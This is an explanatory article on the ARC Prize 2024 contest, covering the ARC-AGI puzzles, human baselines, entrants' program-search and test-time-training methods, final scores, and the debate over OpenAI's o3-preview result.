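# ARC Prize 2024: what the contest and its technical report found, and how the findings held up

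## The puzzles, the early results and the rules of the contest, 2019 to June 2024

ARC Prize 2024 was a public artificial intelligence competition that ran from 11 June to 10 November 2024. It offered $600,000 to the first team whose program could solve 85% of a hidden set of 100 visual puzzles. The puzzles belong to the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, published in 2019. The corpus was renamed ARC-AGI for the contest, after "artificial general intelligence", a loose term for a machine whose thinking is about as broad as a human's. It is now called ARC-AGI-1.

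Chollet hosted the contest with Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier. In December 2024 they published a technical report with Gregory Kamradt and Bryan Landers on what the entrants had tried. Nobody won the grand prize; ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the contest, lists 53.5% as the top winning score. *PotARCin* (2026) notes that AI models now score close to the maximum on the puzzles. The organizers have moved on to harder sets, ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3.

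### Intelligence as efficiency

Most tests of AI measure skill at a known task, such as chess or translation. In the 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet objected that developers can produce such skill by supplying enough data or hand-written rules. With enough practice games or rules, a program can play superb chess and be unable to do anything else. Its score then reflects the data and the programmers' work at least as much as any intelligence in the program.

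He therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. The formal version uses algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in something by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Leaving out some weights, it comes to this:

intelligence = average over tasks of [generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

Priors are the useful knowledge a system has before it starts the task. Experience is the information it takes in while learning. Generalization difficulty is high when the situations the system must handle differ greatly from the ones it has practised on. If two systems reach the same skill at the same task, the one with fewer priors and less experience counts as more intelligent.

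Nobody can calculate this number for a real system, because no general method exists for finding shortest programs. ARC is a practical stand-in. It limits experience by giving only a few examples of each rule, and keeps the generalization difficulty high by giving each task its own rule. It is designed to level the priors by relying on knowledge people have from early childhood, such as what an object is, how to count, and simple geometry.

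All of that fails if developers know the tasks in advance, because they could then work out the rules themselves and write them into their programs. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* says they would "risk encoding their intelligence into the solution." The tasks used to score entries therefore have to stay secret.

The definition has been better received than the idea that ARC measures it. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts efficiency in acquiring skills as one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion reduces to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a test built from one class of abstraction puzzle may measure only aptitude for that class. The organizers conceded part of this a day after the launch, when ARC Prize (2024) called beating the test "necessary, but not sufficient"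 for general intelligence. Even the claim that it is necessary is uncertain, because it assumes that no system could be generally intelligent and still bad at coloured-grid puzzles.

### One task, worked by hand

Each task consists of grids of at most 30 by 30 cells. A cell holds one of ten values, which people see as colours and programs usually receive as the digits 0 to 9. The solver gets demonstration pairs, each an input grid with its correct output. According to ARC Prize's guide to the format, a task has two to ten of these pairs, with a median of three. The solver must then produce the output for a test input, or occasionally for two or three. It has to choose the size of the output grid as well as fill it in, and a single wrong cell makes the answer wrong. The 2024 contest allowed two attempts per test input.

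The public task numbered 007bbfb7 is small enough to do on paper. One of its demonstration pairs has this input, where 0 is black and 4 is yellow:

```
4 0 4
0 0 0
0 4 0
```

and this output:

```
4 0 4  0 0 0  4 0 4
0 0 0  0 0 0  0 0 0
0 4 0  0 0 0  0 4 0

0 0 0  0 0 0  0 0 0
0 0 0  0 0 0  0 0 0
0 0 0  0 0 0  0 0 0

0 0 0  4 0 4  0 0 0
0 0 0  0 0 0  0 0 0
0 0 0  0 4 0  0 0 0
```

The gaps are only there to make the grid easier to read. The programmer Ciro Santilli has written out how a person might reason here. The output is three times as wide and three times as high as the input, which suggests dividing it into nine blocks of the input's size. Each block is either black or a copy of the input. Santilli concludes that each cell of the input determines which of the two appears in the corresponding block. The input has yellow cells at top left, top right and bottom middle, and the copies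 are in those positions.

With only this pair to go on, a solver could also suppose that copies always go in those three places, whatever the input. Another grid from the same task rules that out:

```
0 7 7
7 7 7
0 7 7
```

Here only the top-left and bottom-left cells are black. So the blocks at top left and bottom left should be black, and the other seven should be copies:

```
0 0 0  0 7 7  0 7 7
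0 0 0  7 7 7  7 7 7
0 0 0  0 7 7  0 7 7

0 7 7  0 7 7  0 7 7
7 7 7  7 7 7  7 7 7
0 7 7  0 7 7  0 7 7

0 0 0  0 7 7  0 7 7
0 0 0  7 7 7  7 7 7
0 0 0  0 7 7  0 7 7
```

That is the correct answer. The rule does not help with the next task, which might involve extending a line until it hits a wall or counting shapes.

### Four sets of tasks

ARC-AGI-1 has 1,000 tasks in four sets, and a score means little unless one knows which set it comes from.

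| Set | Tasks | Who can see it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public training | 400, easier | Anyone | Developing and training a system |
| Public evaluation | 400, harder | Anyone | Researchers' tests of their own systems |
| Semi-private evaluation | 100, harder | Unpublished, but commercial models' servers receive the tasks | Checking results from commercial models |
| Private evaluation | 100, harder | Nobody outside the organization | Deciding the prizes |

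The organizers had intended the three evaluation sets to be equally hard, but in mid-2024 they found signs that the sets were not. They ran five systems on both the public and the semi-private sets. ARC Prize reported that the winning program of 2020 scored 39% on the public set and 17% on the semi-private set. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 21% to 14%, and OpenAI's GPT-4o from 9% to 5%. One explanation is that the public tasks are easier. Another is that the systems had an advantage on them, because the public answers are on GitHub, which many language models train on, and developers tune their programs to the examples they can see.

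The fifth system, however, scored about the same on both sets. This method, by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, has GPT-4o write thousands of small programs, and it scored 42% on the public set and 43% on the semi-private one. With 100 tasks, a score near 40% has a standard error of about five points, so the result could mask a modest difference in difficulty but not a drop as large as the 2020 winner's. Difficulty alone therefore probably does not explain the gap.

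### How well people do

Chollet said in 2019 that a typical person could solve most of the evaluation tasks, but for years hardly anyone tested this. When the contest opened, the usual figure for human performance was 84%, from a 2021 New York University study in which online workers tried forty tasks. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2024) pointed out in *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge* that all forty came from the easier training set.

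The organizers could cite only two testers for the private set, who scored 97% and 98%. Their scores show that nearly all the hidden tasks can be solved, but two people are too few to show much about how well people in general would do.

A much larger study came out in September 2024, while the contest was running. For *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,729 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and gave most of them five random tasks each. About ten people tried each public evaluation task, with three attempts apiece. Nobody solved five of the 400 tasks, but at least one person solved each of the others (98.8%). The average worker got 64.2% right in three attempts, and 60.2% in the two attempts that the contest allowed. Some workers gave up partway, so LeGris and colleagues put the three-attempt average between 55.9% and 68.9%. A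 third of the participants solved every task they tried, and a sixth solved none.

"Humans can solve 99% of ARC" and "humans score about 60% on ARC" are both true. The 99% is the share of tasks solved by at least one of ten people, and it would rise further if a hundred people tried each task. LeGris and colleagues treat it as a measure of competence, meaning what people can do in principle. The 60% is the average score of ordinary people working for $10 and a possible $1 bonus, and it would change with different pay or a different group. The average is the fairer comparison for a single AI system. The 99% should be compared with another pooled score, such as the 49% of private tasks that at least one entry solved in the 2020 contest.

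### From 20% to 33% in three years

That first contest took place on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. The winning entry solved 20% of the private set by brute-force program search. It tried combinations of operations from a small hand-written library, such as rotating a grid or cropping it to one object, until one combination turned the demonstration inputs into their outputs. Deep-learning entries, which used large trained neural networks, all scored 1% or less, although deep learning was behind nearly every other advance in AI at the time.

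More contests followed, and by the end of 2023 the best score on the private set was 33%. (Mitchell and ARC Prize's own launch material both say 34%.) Over the same years, language models had gone from curiosities to products with many millions of users, and had reached high scores on one benchmark after another. ARC Prize drew a conclusion from this contrast on the contest's home page: "AGI progress has stalled. New ideas are needed." It argued that language models had absorbed vast amounts of text, yet could not adapt to simple problems that were missing from it. It also argued that commercial pressure had led the top laboratories to stop publishing their methods and was pulling researchers towards "a dead end."

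Scores on ARC had moved slowly, but a benchmark that few people work on tends to show slow progress whatever the state of the field. By Mitchell's account, ARC had a small and devoted following until the 2024 contest, and most people in AI barely knew of it. Computing limits also contributed, since the leading 2023 entry had used all the running time the rules allowed. Stalled ARC scores would mean that progress towards general intelligence had stalled only if one accepted Chollet's definition of it. The home page called the rival definition, the ability to automate most economically valuable work, "consensus but wrong." Someone who held that definition could see very fast progress in the same years.

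### The rules of the 2024 contest

The prize money was meant to attract people who had been ignoring ARC and to make their methods public. Besides the $600,000 grand prize, the contest offered $50,000 to the five highest-scoring teams, half of it for first place, and $75,000 for the best papers. Some articles from the time give other amounts, including $500,000 for the grand prize.

A team had to publish its code to claim any of the prize money. If somebody reached 85% and kept the method secret, the contest would continue until someone else reproduced the result openly.

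The 85% target was a judgement call. At launch the organizers described it as the average human score on the public evaluation set, which no published study had measured. ARC Prize corrected this within about a day, calling the target "somewhat arbitrary" and saying that the organizers had considered going as high as 95 to 100%. They had settled on a score high enough to count as solving the test but low enough to allow for flaws in it. The target is about 25 points above the average online worker's score on the public evaluation tasks, as H-ARC later measured it, and 12 points below the score of the weaker of the two testers on the private set.

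Entries ran on Kaggle's machines for at most 12 hours, or about seven minutes per task, on a single P100, a graphics processor that Nvidia introduced in 2016. This was still much more computation than the previous contest allowed, which was five hours on a weaker processor. ARC Prize gave cost as one reason for the limit, but the main reason was Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency, by which a system that tries every possible program in a data centre shows little intelligence. The organizers thought such a search would work and would not be very expensive.

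Entries also had no internet access. This kept the hidden tasks from leaking and ruled out GPT-4o, Claude and every other model that runs only on its owner's servers. Teams could use downloadable models, such as Meta's Llama 3.

Mitchell, who admires ARC but dislikes its new name, worried about the effect of the prize money. She cited Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Competitors might find ways to raise their scores on 100 fixed tasks that had little to do with abstraction, so she suggested changing the hidden tasks continually. The organizers kept them fixed, and the 2024 contest used the private set that Chollet had made in 2019.

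The organizers opened a second leaderboard, ARC-AGI-Pub, for testing large commercial models. It allowed internet access and set no limit on hardware or running time, but a run could cost at most $10,000. Entrants reported a score on the public evaluation set, and the organizers then ran the same system on the semi-private set to check whether the scores agreed. They could not use the private set because a task sent to a company's server is no longer secret. ARC-AGI-Pub carried no prizes, but the organizers set aside $150,000 for verification. An entrant who beat the current record by at least 1% could reclaim up to $2,500 in model fees from this fund.

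## The 2024 contest: program search, test-time training and the final scores

Entrants used two main approaches to the puzzles. In program synthesis, also called induction, a system searches for a program that turns every demonstration input into its output, then runs that program on the test input. In transduction, a neural network writes out the answer grid directly. Induction lets a system check a program against the demonstration pairs before relying on it. Transduction has no such check for a predicted grid, but it doesn't require putting the rule into code.

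### Program search

Some entrants still used brute-force search, the method that had won the 2020 contest. Such a system combines grid operations from a domain-specific language (DSL), a small programming language built for one kind of problem. It tries every operation alone, then every sequence of two, then every sequence of three. An entrant called alijs reached 40% on the private set this way.

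The number of possible sequences grows exponentially with program length. A DSL with 100 operations allows 10,000 two-step programs, a million three-step programs and ten billion five-step programs. Adding operations brings more tasks within reach, but each extra step then multiplies the number of programs by more. This combinatorial explosion limits blind search to rules that short programs can express.

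A language model that has learned to code can narrow the search, because the programs it writes for a task usually have something to do with that task. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, spent about six days in June 2024 building a system on this idea. Greenblatt's *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (2024) describes four steps:

1. GPT-4o receives the task as an image and as text, along with worked examples of careful reasoning. It reasons about the rule and writes a Python program to carry it out. Greenblatt repeated this about 5,000 times per task.
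2. The system runs each program on the demonstration pairs and compares the results with the correct outputs.
3. It picks the 12 failed programs that came closest. GPT-4o receives each one with a list of the cells it got wrong, and tries to repair it. This adds about 3,000 programs.
4. Every program that reproduces all the demonstration pairs then runs on the test input, and the most common output grids become the answers.

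The system solved 50% of a sample of 100 public evaluation tasks with three guesses, and 48% with the two guesses that the contest allowed. Without the repair step, it solved 37%. Each doubling of the number of programs added about three percentage points, so Greenblatt estimated that he would have needed 100,000 programs per task to reach 50% by sampling alone. GPT-4o could not reliably read the colours in an image of a grid larger than 12 by 12, and its programs were often off by one cell, so many failures had little to do with reasoning.

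Greenblatt at first presented the result as a record because the best earlier system had scored 34%. That score was on the private set, and commenters pointed out that the earlier system had scored above 50% on the public tasks. One commenter also warned that GPT-4o's training data included the public tasks. The official test was more informative. Greenblatt's system did about equally well on the public and semi-private sets, whereas a system that depended on remembered answers should have done worse on the unpublished semi-private tasks. According to ARC Prize, GPT-4o wrote 2,048 programs per task for that test.

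The result also added to a dispute about what language models can do. Chollet had said in a podcast that they fail at ARC because they are "basically frozen at inference time", meaning that they learn nothing while answering. Greenblatt replied that 6,000 random Python programs would almost never include a correct one, so GPT-4o must have learned something about each rule from the examples in its prompt, even if much less than a person would. Chollet's answer, which a commenter quoted under the post, was that writing many programs and checking them is program synthesis, with the language model supplying intuition about where to search. Both accounts fit the scores. GPT-4o alone got 5% on the semi-private set, so much of the score came from the search, but the search would have failed without the model.

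At the end of the contest Jeremy Berman, a software entrepreneur, beat Greenblatt's score by relying more on repair. His *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* describes a process modelled on evolution. Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes a first generation of Python functions. The system ranks them by how many demonstration pairs they solve completely, and breaks ties by the number of correct cells. Claude then receives the best functions as "parents", along with their errors, and writes the next generation. The process stops when functions solve all the pairs, or after four generations.

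If thirty functions solve the first two pairs and only one solves the third, ranking discards that one, even though it contains the idea the others lack. Berman therefore ran a second track in which each prompt pooled several parents, including at least one that solved each pair for which a solution had been found.

Berman's system scored 53.6% on the semi-private set with at most 500 functions per task, far fewer than Greenblatt had used. Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone had scored 14%. It is unclear how much of the gain came from evolution, because Berman also had a stronger model than Greenblatt. In his one sizeable comparison, on 60 of the easier training tasks, four generations of 50 functions solved 45 tasks and a single generation of 200 solved 42, a difference that could easily be chance. Imbue's *Beating ARC-AGI-2 with Code Evolution* (2026) reports that the approach scored 95% on the harder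 successor set with a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Test-time training

A language model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, normally stay fixed once the model is in use. In test-time training, the system briefly retrains the model on the demonstration pairs of the task it is about to solve. Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman, of team MindsAI, pioneered this on ARC, and an early version of their system won the 2023 ARCathon, one of the ARC contests held after the first. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (Akyürek, Damani and colleagues, 2024) is a detailed public account of how such a system works.

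They began with an eight-billion-weight version of Llama 3 and trained it on artificial puzzles. Some came from programs by the researcher Michael Hodel that can produce any number of new examples of the 400 public training tasks. Others came from 6,426 puzzle generators that GPT-4 and GPT-4o had written. After this training, the model solved 18.3% of the public evaluation tasks.

A new task doesn't include the answer to the test grid, but its demonstration pairs include their outputs. The system can hide one of those outputs and train on predicting it from the other pairs. A task with pairs A, B and C gives three of these leave-one-out tasks: predict C from A and B, B from A and C, and A from B and C.

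Three practice tasks are very few, so the system makes altered copies, a step called augmentation. Rotating and reflecting a grid gives eight orientations, including the original, which turns three tasks into 24. The system applies the same change to every grid in a task, so the copy still has a consistent rule. If shapes fall to the bottom in the original, they move to the left in a copy turned clockwise. Shuffling the ten colours gives up to 3,628,800 recolourings of each copy. Akyürek and colleagues also shifted and enlarged grids, reordered the pairs, and capped the total at 250 practice tasks.

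Retraining all eight billion weights for every puzzle would be slow. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each large matrix of weights W and learns a small correction to it. Leaving out a scaling constant, the new matrix is

W′ = W + BA

where B is a tall, narrow matrix and A a short, wide one. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. Akyürek and colleagues made B 128 columns wide and A 128 rows high, so the two together hold about one million. Each task gets its own correction, which the system does not carry over to the next task.

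The adapted model then predicts the test output for several rotated and reflected versions of the task. The system undoes the rotation or reflection in each prediction, then votes in two rounds. The first round keeps the three most common answers for each orientation, and the second selects the two most common of these as the two attempts.

Akyürek and colleagues removed parts of their method one at a time to find out which mattered. They tested a smaller model, with one billion weights, on 80 public evaluation tasks.

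| Version | Tasks solved out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Full method | 29 |
| Training only on the outputs held out as tests | 26 |
| One shared correction for all tasks | 22 |
| Single pairs instead of leave-one-out tasks | 18 |
| No augmented copies | 13 |
| No test-time training | 5 |

Augmentation made the largest difference of any single part. The 80 tasks were also used to choose the training settings, so the totals may be slightly too high, but that could hardly explain a jump from 5 to 29.

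Test-time training raised the eight-billion-weight model's score on all 400 public evaluation tasks from 18.3% to 47.1%. The score reached 53.0% when the training started from a model that a team led from Cornell University had prepared for ARC. People sometimes quote higher scores from the same work, 61.9% and 62.8%, but those also relied on programs written by a separate model.

MindsAI's system took much the same approach with a different base model. Cole and Osman (2025), in *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater*, report that voting over altered copies multiplied their score on the private set by 2.6, and that test-time training then roughly tripled it. They also tried having the model write code, but found that predicting the grid directly worked better. Hodel joined them for the 2024 contest, where the team got the highest score, 55.5%, but could not win a prize because it chose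 not to release its code. Cole and Osman later reported 58% on the private set.

### How the winners chose their answers

A team called the ARChitects won first prize with a score of 53.5%. They also used test-time training, but put unusual effort into choosing which of several candidate answers to submit. *Product of Experts with LLMs* (Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann, 2025) describes a refined version of the winning system.

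A language model fills in a grid one cell at a time and assigns a probability to each colour it might write next. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen colours gives the probability of the whole grid. The ARChitects' program explores the possible grids branch by branch and abandons a branch once its probability falls below 9%. Each search can find at most eleven complete grids, since their probabilities cannot add up to more than 100%. The program repeats the search on 16 versions of the task, with different orientations and colours, and collects the candidates.

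The ARChitects' system then computes each candidate's probability in another 16 versions of the task and multiplies the results. Suppose there were only two versions, and candidate X had a probability of 70% in one and 2% in the other, while candidate Y had 20% and 30%. The products are 0.014 for X and 0.06 for Y, so the system would select Y, even though X has the higher average, 36% against 25%.

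The rule works because a model that writes a grid cell by cell cannot correct an early mistake, and rotating the grid changes which corner it writes first. A wrong answer that seems likely in one order will often seem unlikely in another, whereas the correct answer should remain plausible in all of them. On the public evaluation set, choosing by product scored 71.6%, against 66.6% for choosing by average. The correct grid was among the candidates for 76% of the tasks, so the rule seldom missed it when it was available.

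Franzen and colleagues also measured what each stage contributed on the public set. The model scored 18.3% after its initial training on ARC puzzles and 44.5% with test-time training. Sampling answers from 16 altered versions of each puzzle raised the score to 62.5%. Scoring those answers by product raised it to 67.6%, and the branch-by-branch search raised it to 71.6%. Test-time training gave the largest single gain, 26.2 points, but the three later steps together added slightly more, 27.1 points.

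### Do the two methods solve different tasks?

The Cornell-led team won the $50,000 first prize for papers with *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2024), which directly compared the two methods. The team trained two copies of the same eight-billion-parameter Llama model on the same puzzles, one to write a Python program for each task and the other to predict the answer grid.

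Li and colleagues built the training data from 160 hand-written "seeds", each containing a description of a puzzle, a program that solves it and another that generates its input grids. Language models recombined the seeds into new puzzles. The largest collection, which included material from other sources, had 400,000 puzzles. That seems far from Chollet's ideal of learning from a few examples. Li and colleagues reply that the 160 seeds are the real training data and the rest is computation, so their method needs few examples but a lot of computing. This is only partly convincing, because the language models that recombined the seeds already contained a great deal of knowledge.

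On the public evaluation set, the program-writing model scored 38%, and the grid-predicting model, with test-time training, scored 43%. The combined system scored 56.75%. It used a program's answer if any program fitted all the demonstration pairs, and otherwise used the predicted grid. About 9% of the programs that fitted all the demonstration pairs still gave a wrong answer on the test grid.

Combining the two kinds of model helped because they solved different tasks. In an earlier experiment with smaller training sets, one model failed on most of the tasks that the other solved. To check that this difference wasn't due to chance, Li and colleagues retrained both kinds many times from different random starting points, and models of the same kind kept solving similar tasks. Programs did better at counting and at rules with several steps, while direct prediction did better at judgements such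 as whether a shape is more horizontal or more vertical.

Better test-time training narrowed the difference. Akyürek and colleagues found that the Cornell grid-predicting model originally solved 42% of the tasks that the program-writing model could solve, and 73.5% with their version of test-time training. Adding the programs still raised the score from 53.0% to about 62%, so some of the difference remained.

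*Searching Latent Program Spaces*, by Bonnet and Macfarlane, took third place among the papers with a method between program search and test-time training. A network represents a task's rule as a list of numbers, and the system adjusts those numbers until the rule reproduces the demonstration pairs.

Two figures in the organizers' conclusions don't fit all the results. They concluded that the best entries using only one method scored about 40%, but the ARChitects scored 53.5% on the private set by only predicting grids, and Berman's system scored 53.6% on the semi-private set by only writing programs. They also concluded that transduction (predicting grids) reached at most 11% without test-time training, but Li and colleagues list a score of 18% on the private set for a reduced version of their grid-predicting model without it. That is still far below what the leading teams achieved with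 test-time training.

### The final scores

In all, 1,430 teams submitted 17,789 entries, according to ARC Prize (2024). These are the leading results of the Kaggle contest, on the private evaluation set:

| Team | Private set | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| MindsAI | 55.5% | None (code not published) |
| The ARChitects | 53.5% | $25,000 |
| Guillermo Barbadillo | 40% | $10,000 |
| alijs | 40% | $5,000 |
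| William Wu | 37% | $5,000 |
| PoohAI | 37% | $5,000 |

The second-place paper, by Akyürek and colleagues, won $20,000, and the third-place paper won $5,000. Five runners-up, including papers by the ARChitects and Barbadillo, received $2,500 each.

ARC-AGI-Pub, the leaderboard for systems with internet access and larger budgets, ranked entries by their semi-private scores:

| Entry | Semi-private set | Public evaluation set |
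|---|---|---|
| Jeremy Berman | 53.6% | 58.5% |
| MIT and Cornell teams | 47.5% | 62.8% |
| Ryan Greenblatt | 43% | 42% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 18% | 21% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 21% |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 4.5% | 8% |

The last four rows show commercial models on their own, with one attempt per test grid. The best of them, o1-preview, was an early version of an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers.

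The MIT and Cornell entry combined Akyürek and colleagues' test-time training with both of Li and colleagues' models. It had the best public score in the table but scored 15 points lower on the semi-private set, compared with a five-point drop for Berman. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that the semi-private tasks may differ more than the public ones do from the tasks their system trained on. They also acknowledge that the public tasks may have been in Llama 3's original training data.

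Larger budgets raised scores surprisingly little. Berman scored 53.6% on ARC-AGI-Pub, where entrants could spend $10,000 on 500 tasks, or $20 per task. The ARChitects scored 53.5%, and Franzen and colleagues estimated that their refined system cost about two cents per task to run. The two scores come from different sets of 100 tasks, so they are only roughly comparable.

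## The December 2024 report and OpenAI's o3

In their technical report, dated 5 December 2024, the organizers described the entries and drew conclusions from them about the state of AI. Fifteen days later, OpenAI announced that a new model, o3, had scored 87.5% on the semi-private set.

### What the organizers inferred from the contest

When ARC Prize (2024) announced the winners, it said the puzzles had survived five months of scrutiny with $1 million on offer, which it called "strong evidence that the solution does not yet exist." It no longer thought progress towards AGI had stalled, but it still thought new ideas were needed.

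The unclaimed prize is good evidence that nobody willing to publish their methods could reach 85% in 12 hours on one old graphics processor. It is much weaker evidence about everyone else. The rules excluded any model that runs only on its owner's servers, and MindsAI, which had the highest score, preferred to keep its code private. ARC Prize knew of at least seven well-funded startups that had shifted their work towards ARC, and conceded that a prize for open code did not suit such teams. A company hoping to build a business on a solution would have had little reason to give it away for $600,000.

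The best scores on the two leaderboards were within two points of each other, although ARC-AGI-Pub entrants could use about 1,000 times as much computing power and the strongest commercial models. The organizers took this as a sign that ideas matter more than scale. But ARC-AGI-Pub offered no prizes, which may have kept strong teams away, and the leading entries on the two leaderboards used different methods.

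Greenblatt's score rose about three points with each doubling of the number of programs, which gives a rough idea of how much the extra computing helped. A factor of 1,000 is about ten doublings, or 30 points. If that rate applied more widely, the Kaggle teams' methods made up for a handicap of about 30 points, which is impressive but also means that computing mattered a good deal.

A third conclusion was that a search-based system's score means little unless readers know how much computing it used. ARC Prize had noted in September that accuracy rises roughly with the logarithm of the amount of computing, as long as a system can check its candidate answers. In the technical report, it estimated that a system like Greenblatt's would reach 85% if it generated about 100 million programs per task.

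Greenblatt's system scored 43% on the semi-private set with 2,048 programs per task. At three percentage points per doubling, it would need 14 more doublings, or about 34 million programs per task, to reach 85%. A slightly slower rate of 2.7 points gives the organizers' estimate of 100 million. If 2,048 programs used up the $20 per task that ARC-AGI-Pub allowed, 100 million would cost about $1 million per task. These figures hold only if the trend continues far beyond the roughly 8,000 programs per task that Greenblatt tried. It would flatten out earlier if some puzzles need an idea that GPT-4o never produces.

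ARC Prize also predicted that within 12 to 24 months every frontier AI system would use some form of search while answering, and that test-time training would come into wide use from 2026.

### The flaws they admitted

The organizers listed four problems with the private set.

The set has only 100 tasks, so luck can affect the score. A system that could solve 80% of such tasks in the long run would have about a one-in-eight chance of scoring 85% or more on a random set of 100.

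Entrants had also received about 10,000 scores on these tasks over the years. A team that keeps only the changes that raise its score gradually fits its program to the hidden tasks without seeing them. Rolf Pfister and Hansueli Jud of Lab42, the Swiss laboratory that co-hosted the ARCathons, write in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that some participants submitted hundreds of versions to probe the set in this way. The figure of 10,000 is rough. The 2024 contest alone had 17,789 entries, though some may have failed to produce a score.

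The most damaging flaw was that brute force could solve many of the tasks. The winner of the 2020 contest solved only about a fifth of the private set, but 49% of the tasks were solved by at least one team, and according to ARC Prize all of those teams used some variant of brute-force program search. The organizers concluded that a large share of the tasks were poor evidence of general intelligence. An entry could therefore score 53.5% in 2024 while solving only four or five tasks that no 2020 search had solved. However, the 49% figure overstates the strength of brute force, because no single program solved nearly that many tasks.

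Finally, the organizers acknowledged the signs of uneven difficulty between the evaluation sets, though they called this evidence anecdotal.

### The o3 test

OpenAI announced o3, the successor to its reasoning model o1, on 20 December 2024. ARC Prize had tested an early version, now called o3-preview. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), OpenAI asked for two settings, one with 6 samples (complete attempts) per task and one with 1,024. Melanie Mitchell writes in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* (2024) that, as she understands it, the system then submitted its most frequent answer.

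These are the results on the 100 semi-private tasks. Tokens are the word fragments in which a language model reads and writes.

| Samples per task | Score | Tokens, all tasks | Price per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | about $26 | 1.3 minutes |
| 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | about $4,560 | 13.8 minutes |

On the public evaluation set, o3-preview scored 82.8% and 91.5%.

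Even the lower-compute setting beat Berman's record by 22 points, far too large a gap to be due to chance. The higher-compute setting scored 87.5% on 100 tasks, with a standard error of about three points, so o3-preview might well have missed the 85% target on a different 100 tasks. This setting used about 170 times as many tokens as the lower one and scored 12 points higher, a gain of 1.6 points per doubling of tokens.

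People have quoted very different costs for this test, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what it spent. ARC Prize multiplied the number of tokens by the list price of another OpenAI model, and it changed the model twice:

- In December 2024 it gave a price of about $20 per task for the smaller setting, which matches o1's rate of $60 per million tokens. It published no price for the larger one, only the information that it used 172 times as much computing. Pfister and Jud put that at $3,460 per task.
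- In March 2025 it switched to the price of o1-pro, then OpenAI's most expensive model. Sherwood News reported that a puzzle might have cost as much as $30,000.
- In December 2025 it switched to the price of o3-pro, $80 per million tokens, which gives the prices in the table.

For comparison, ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per task. After the test, it required every reported score to include a measure of efficiency, such as cost.

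### Why 87.5% won no prize

The o3-preview score did not qualify for the grand prize because it came from the wrong set of tasks, the model ran on OpenAI's servers instead of offline on Kaggle's hardware, and OpenAI did not publish the model. The larger setting also exceeded the $10,000 limit per run on ARC-AGI-Pub, a leaderboard without prizes. The smaller setting qualified for that leaderboard and took first place.

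After OpenAI announced o3, the organizers could still say that nobody had found an efficient, open solution, and they promised to keep the contest going until somebody did. They revised the technical report on 9 January 2025, almost three weeks after the announcement, without discussing o3. In the abstract, they still called ARC-AGI unbeaten as of 5 December 2024.

ARC Prize also said that a large ensemble of low-compute Kaggle entries could score 81% on the private set. That is close to the target without using OpenAI's models, but ARC Prize did not explain how the ensemble chose between conflicting answers. If it counted a task as solved whenever any entry solved it, as with the 49% figure from 2020, then a contestant could not have scored 81% by combining the programs.

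### Chollet's reading

Chollet, who wrote ARC Prize's account of the test, called o3 "a genuine breakthrough". He thinks of an ordinary language model as a huge store of small programs. Given a prompt, the model retrieves one of them and applies it. It can be very good at familiar tasks, but it cannot combine what it knows into a new program to solve a new problem. He argued that this is why scores rose only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, despite an enormous increase in scale. He thought o3 could make such combinations.

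Chollet did not think o3 was AGI. It failed about 9% of the public evaluation tasks even with 1,024 samples, and some of those were easy for people. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, describes one in which the solver only has to draw lines between single blue squares and make any rectangle blue if a line crosses it. Chollet also expected o3 to score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2, which was still in preparation, and thought a smart person would score over 95%.

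He acknowledged that his explanation of how o3 works was a guess. He suggested that it searches through many possible chains of thought, the written reasoning steps that lead to an answer, while a second model rates how promising they are. He compared this to how AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, searches through possible moves. By the end of the article, however, he stated as fact that o3 overcame the old limitation through "LLM-guided natural language program search."

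Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, disagreed. In Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024), he argued that o3 was probably a single language model that OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts) to reason at length. Such a model would need no search procedure beyond repeated attempts and a vote. The token counts fit this account, since o3 used about 56,000 tokens per sample in both settings, as expected if the expensive run repeated the same process more often. However, the counts do not rule out a search inside each sample, and OpenAI had not published enough to settle the question.

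The disagreement affects how much of o3's result can be credited to new ideas and how much to scale. Chollet took the result as proof that progress depends on new ideas, since no amount of extra computing would have brought GPT-4 to this level. Lambert's simplest explanation was that o3 used the same method as o1, scaled up over about three months. He quotes scores from Knoop of 32% for o1 at a high setting, about 50% for o1 pro and 76% for the cheaper o3 setting. If Lambert is right, a new training method made the jump possible, and scaling it up then produced much of the gain.

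### Had o3 practised for the test?

OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained o3-preview on 75% of the public training set, or 300 tasks. Marcus, in *o3 “ARC AGI” postmortem megathread*, objected that viewers of the announcement could easily have thought the model took the test with no preparation, as a person would. He also complained that the charts made the jump look bigger by leaving out strong results from other groups, including MIT's. He wanted to see the same model's score without the ARC training, which nobody had tested.

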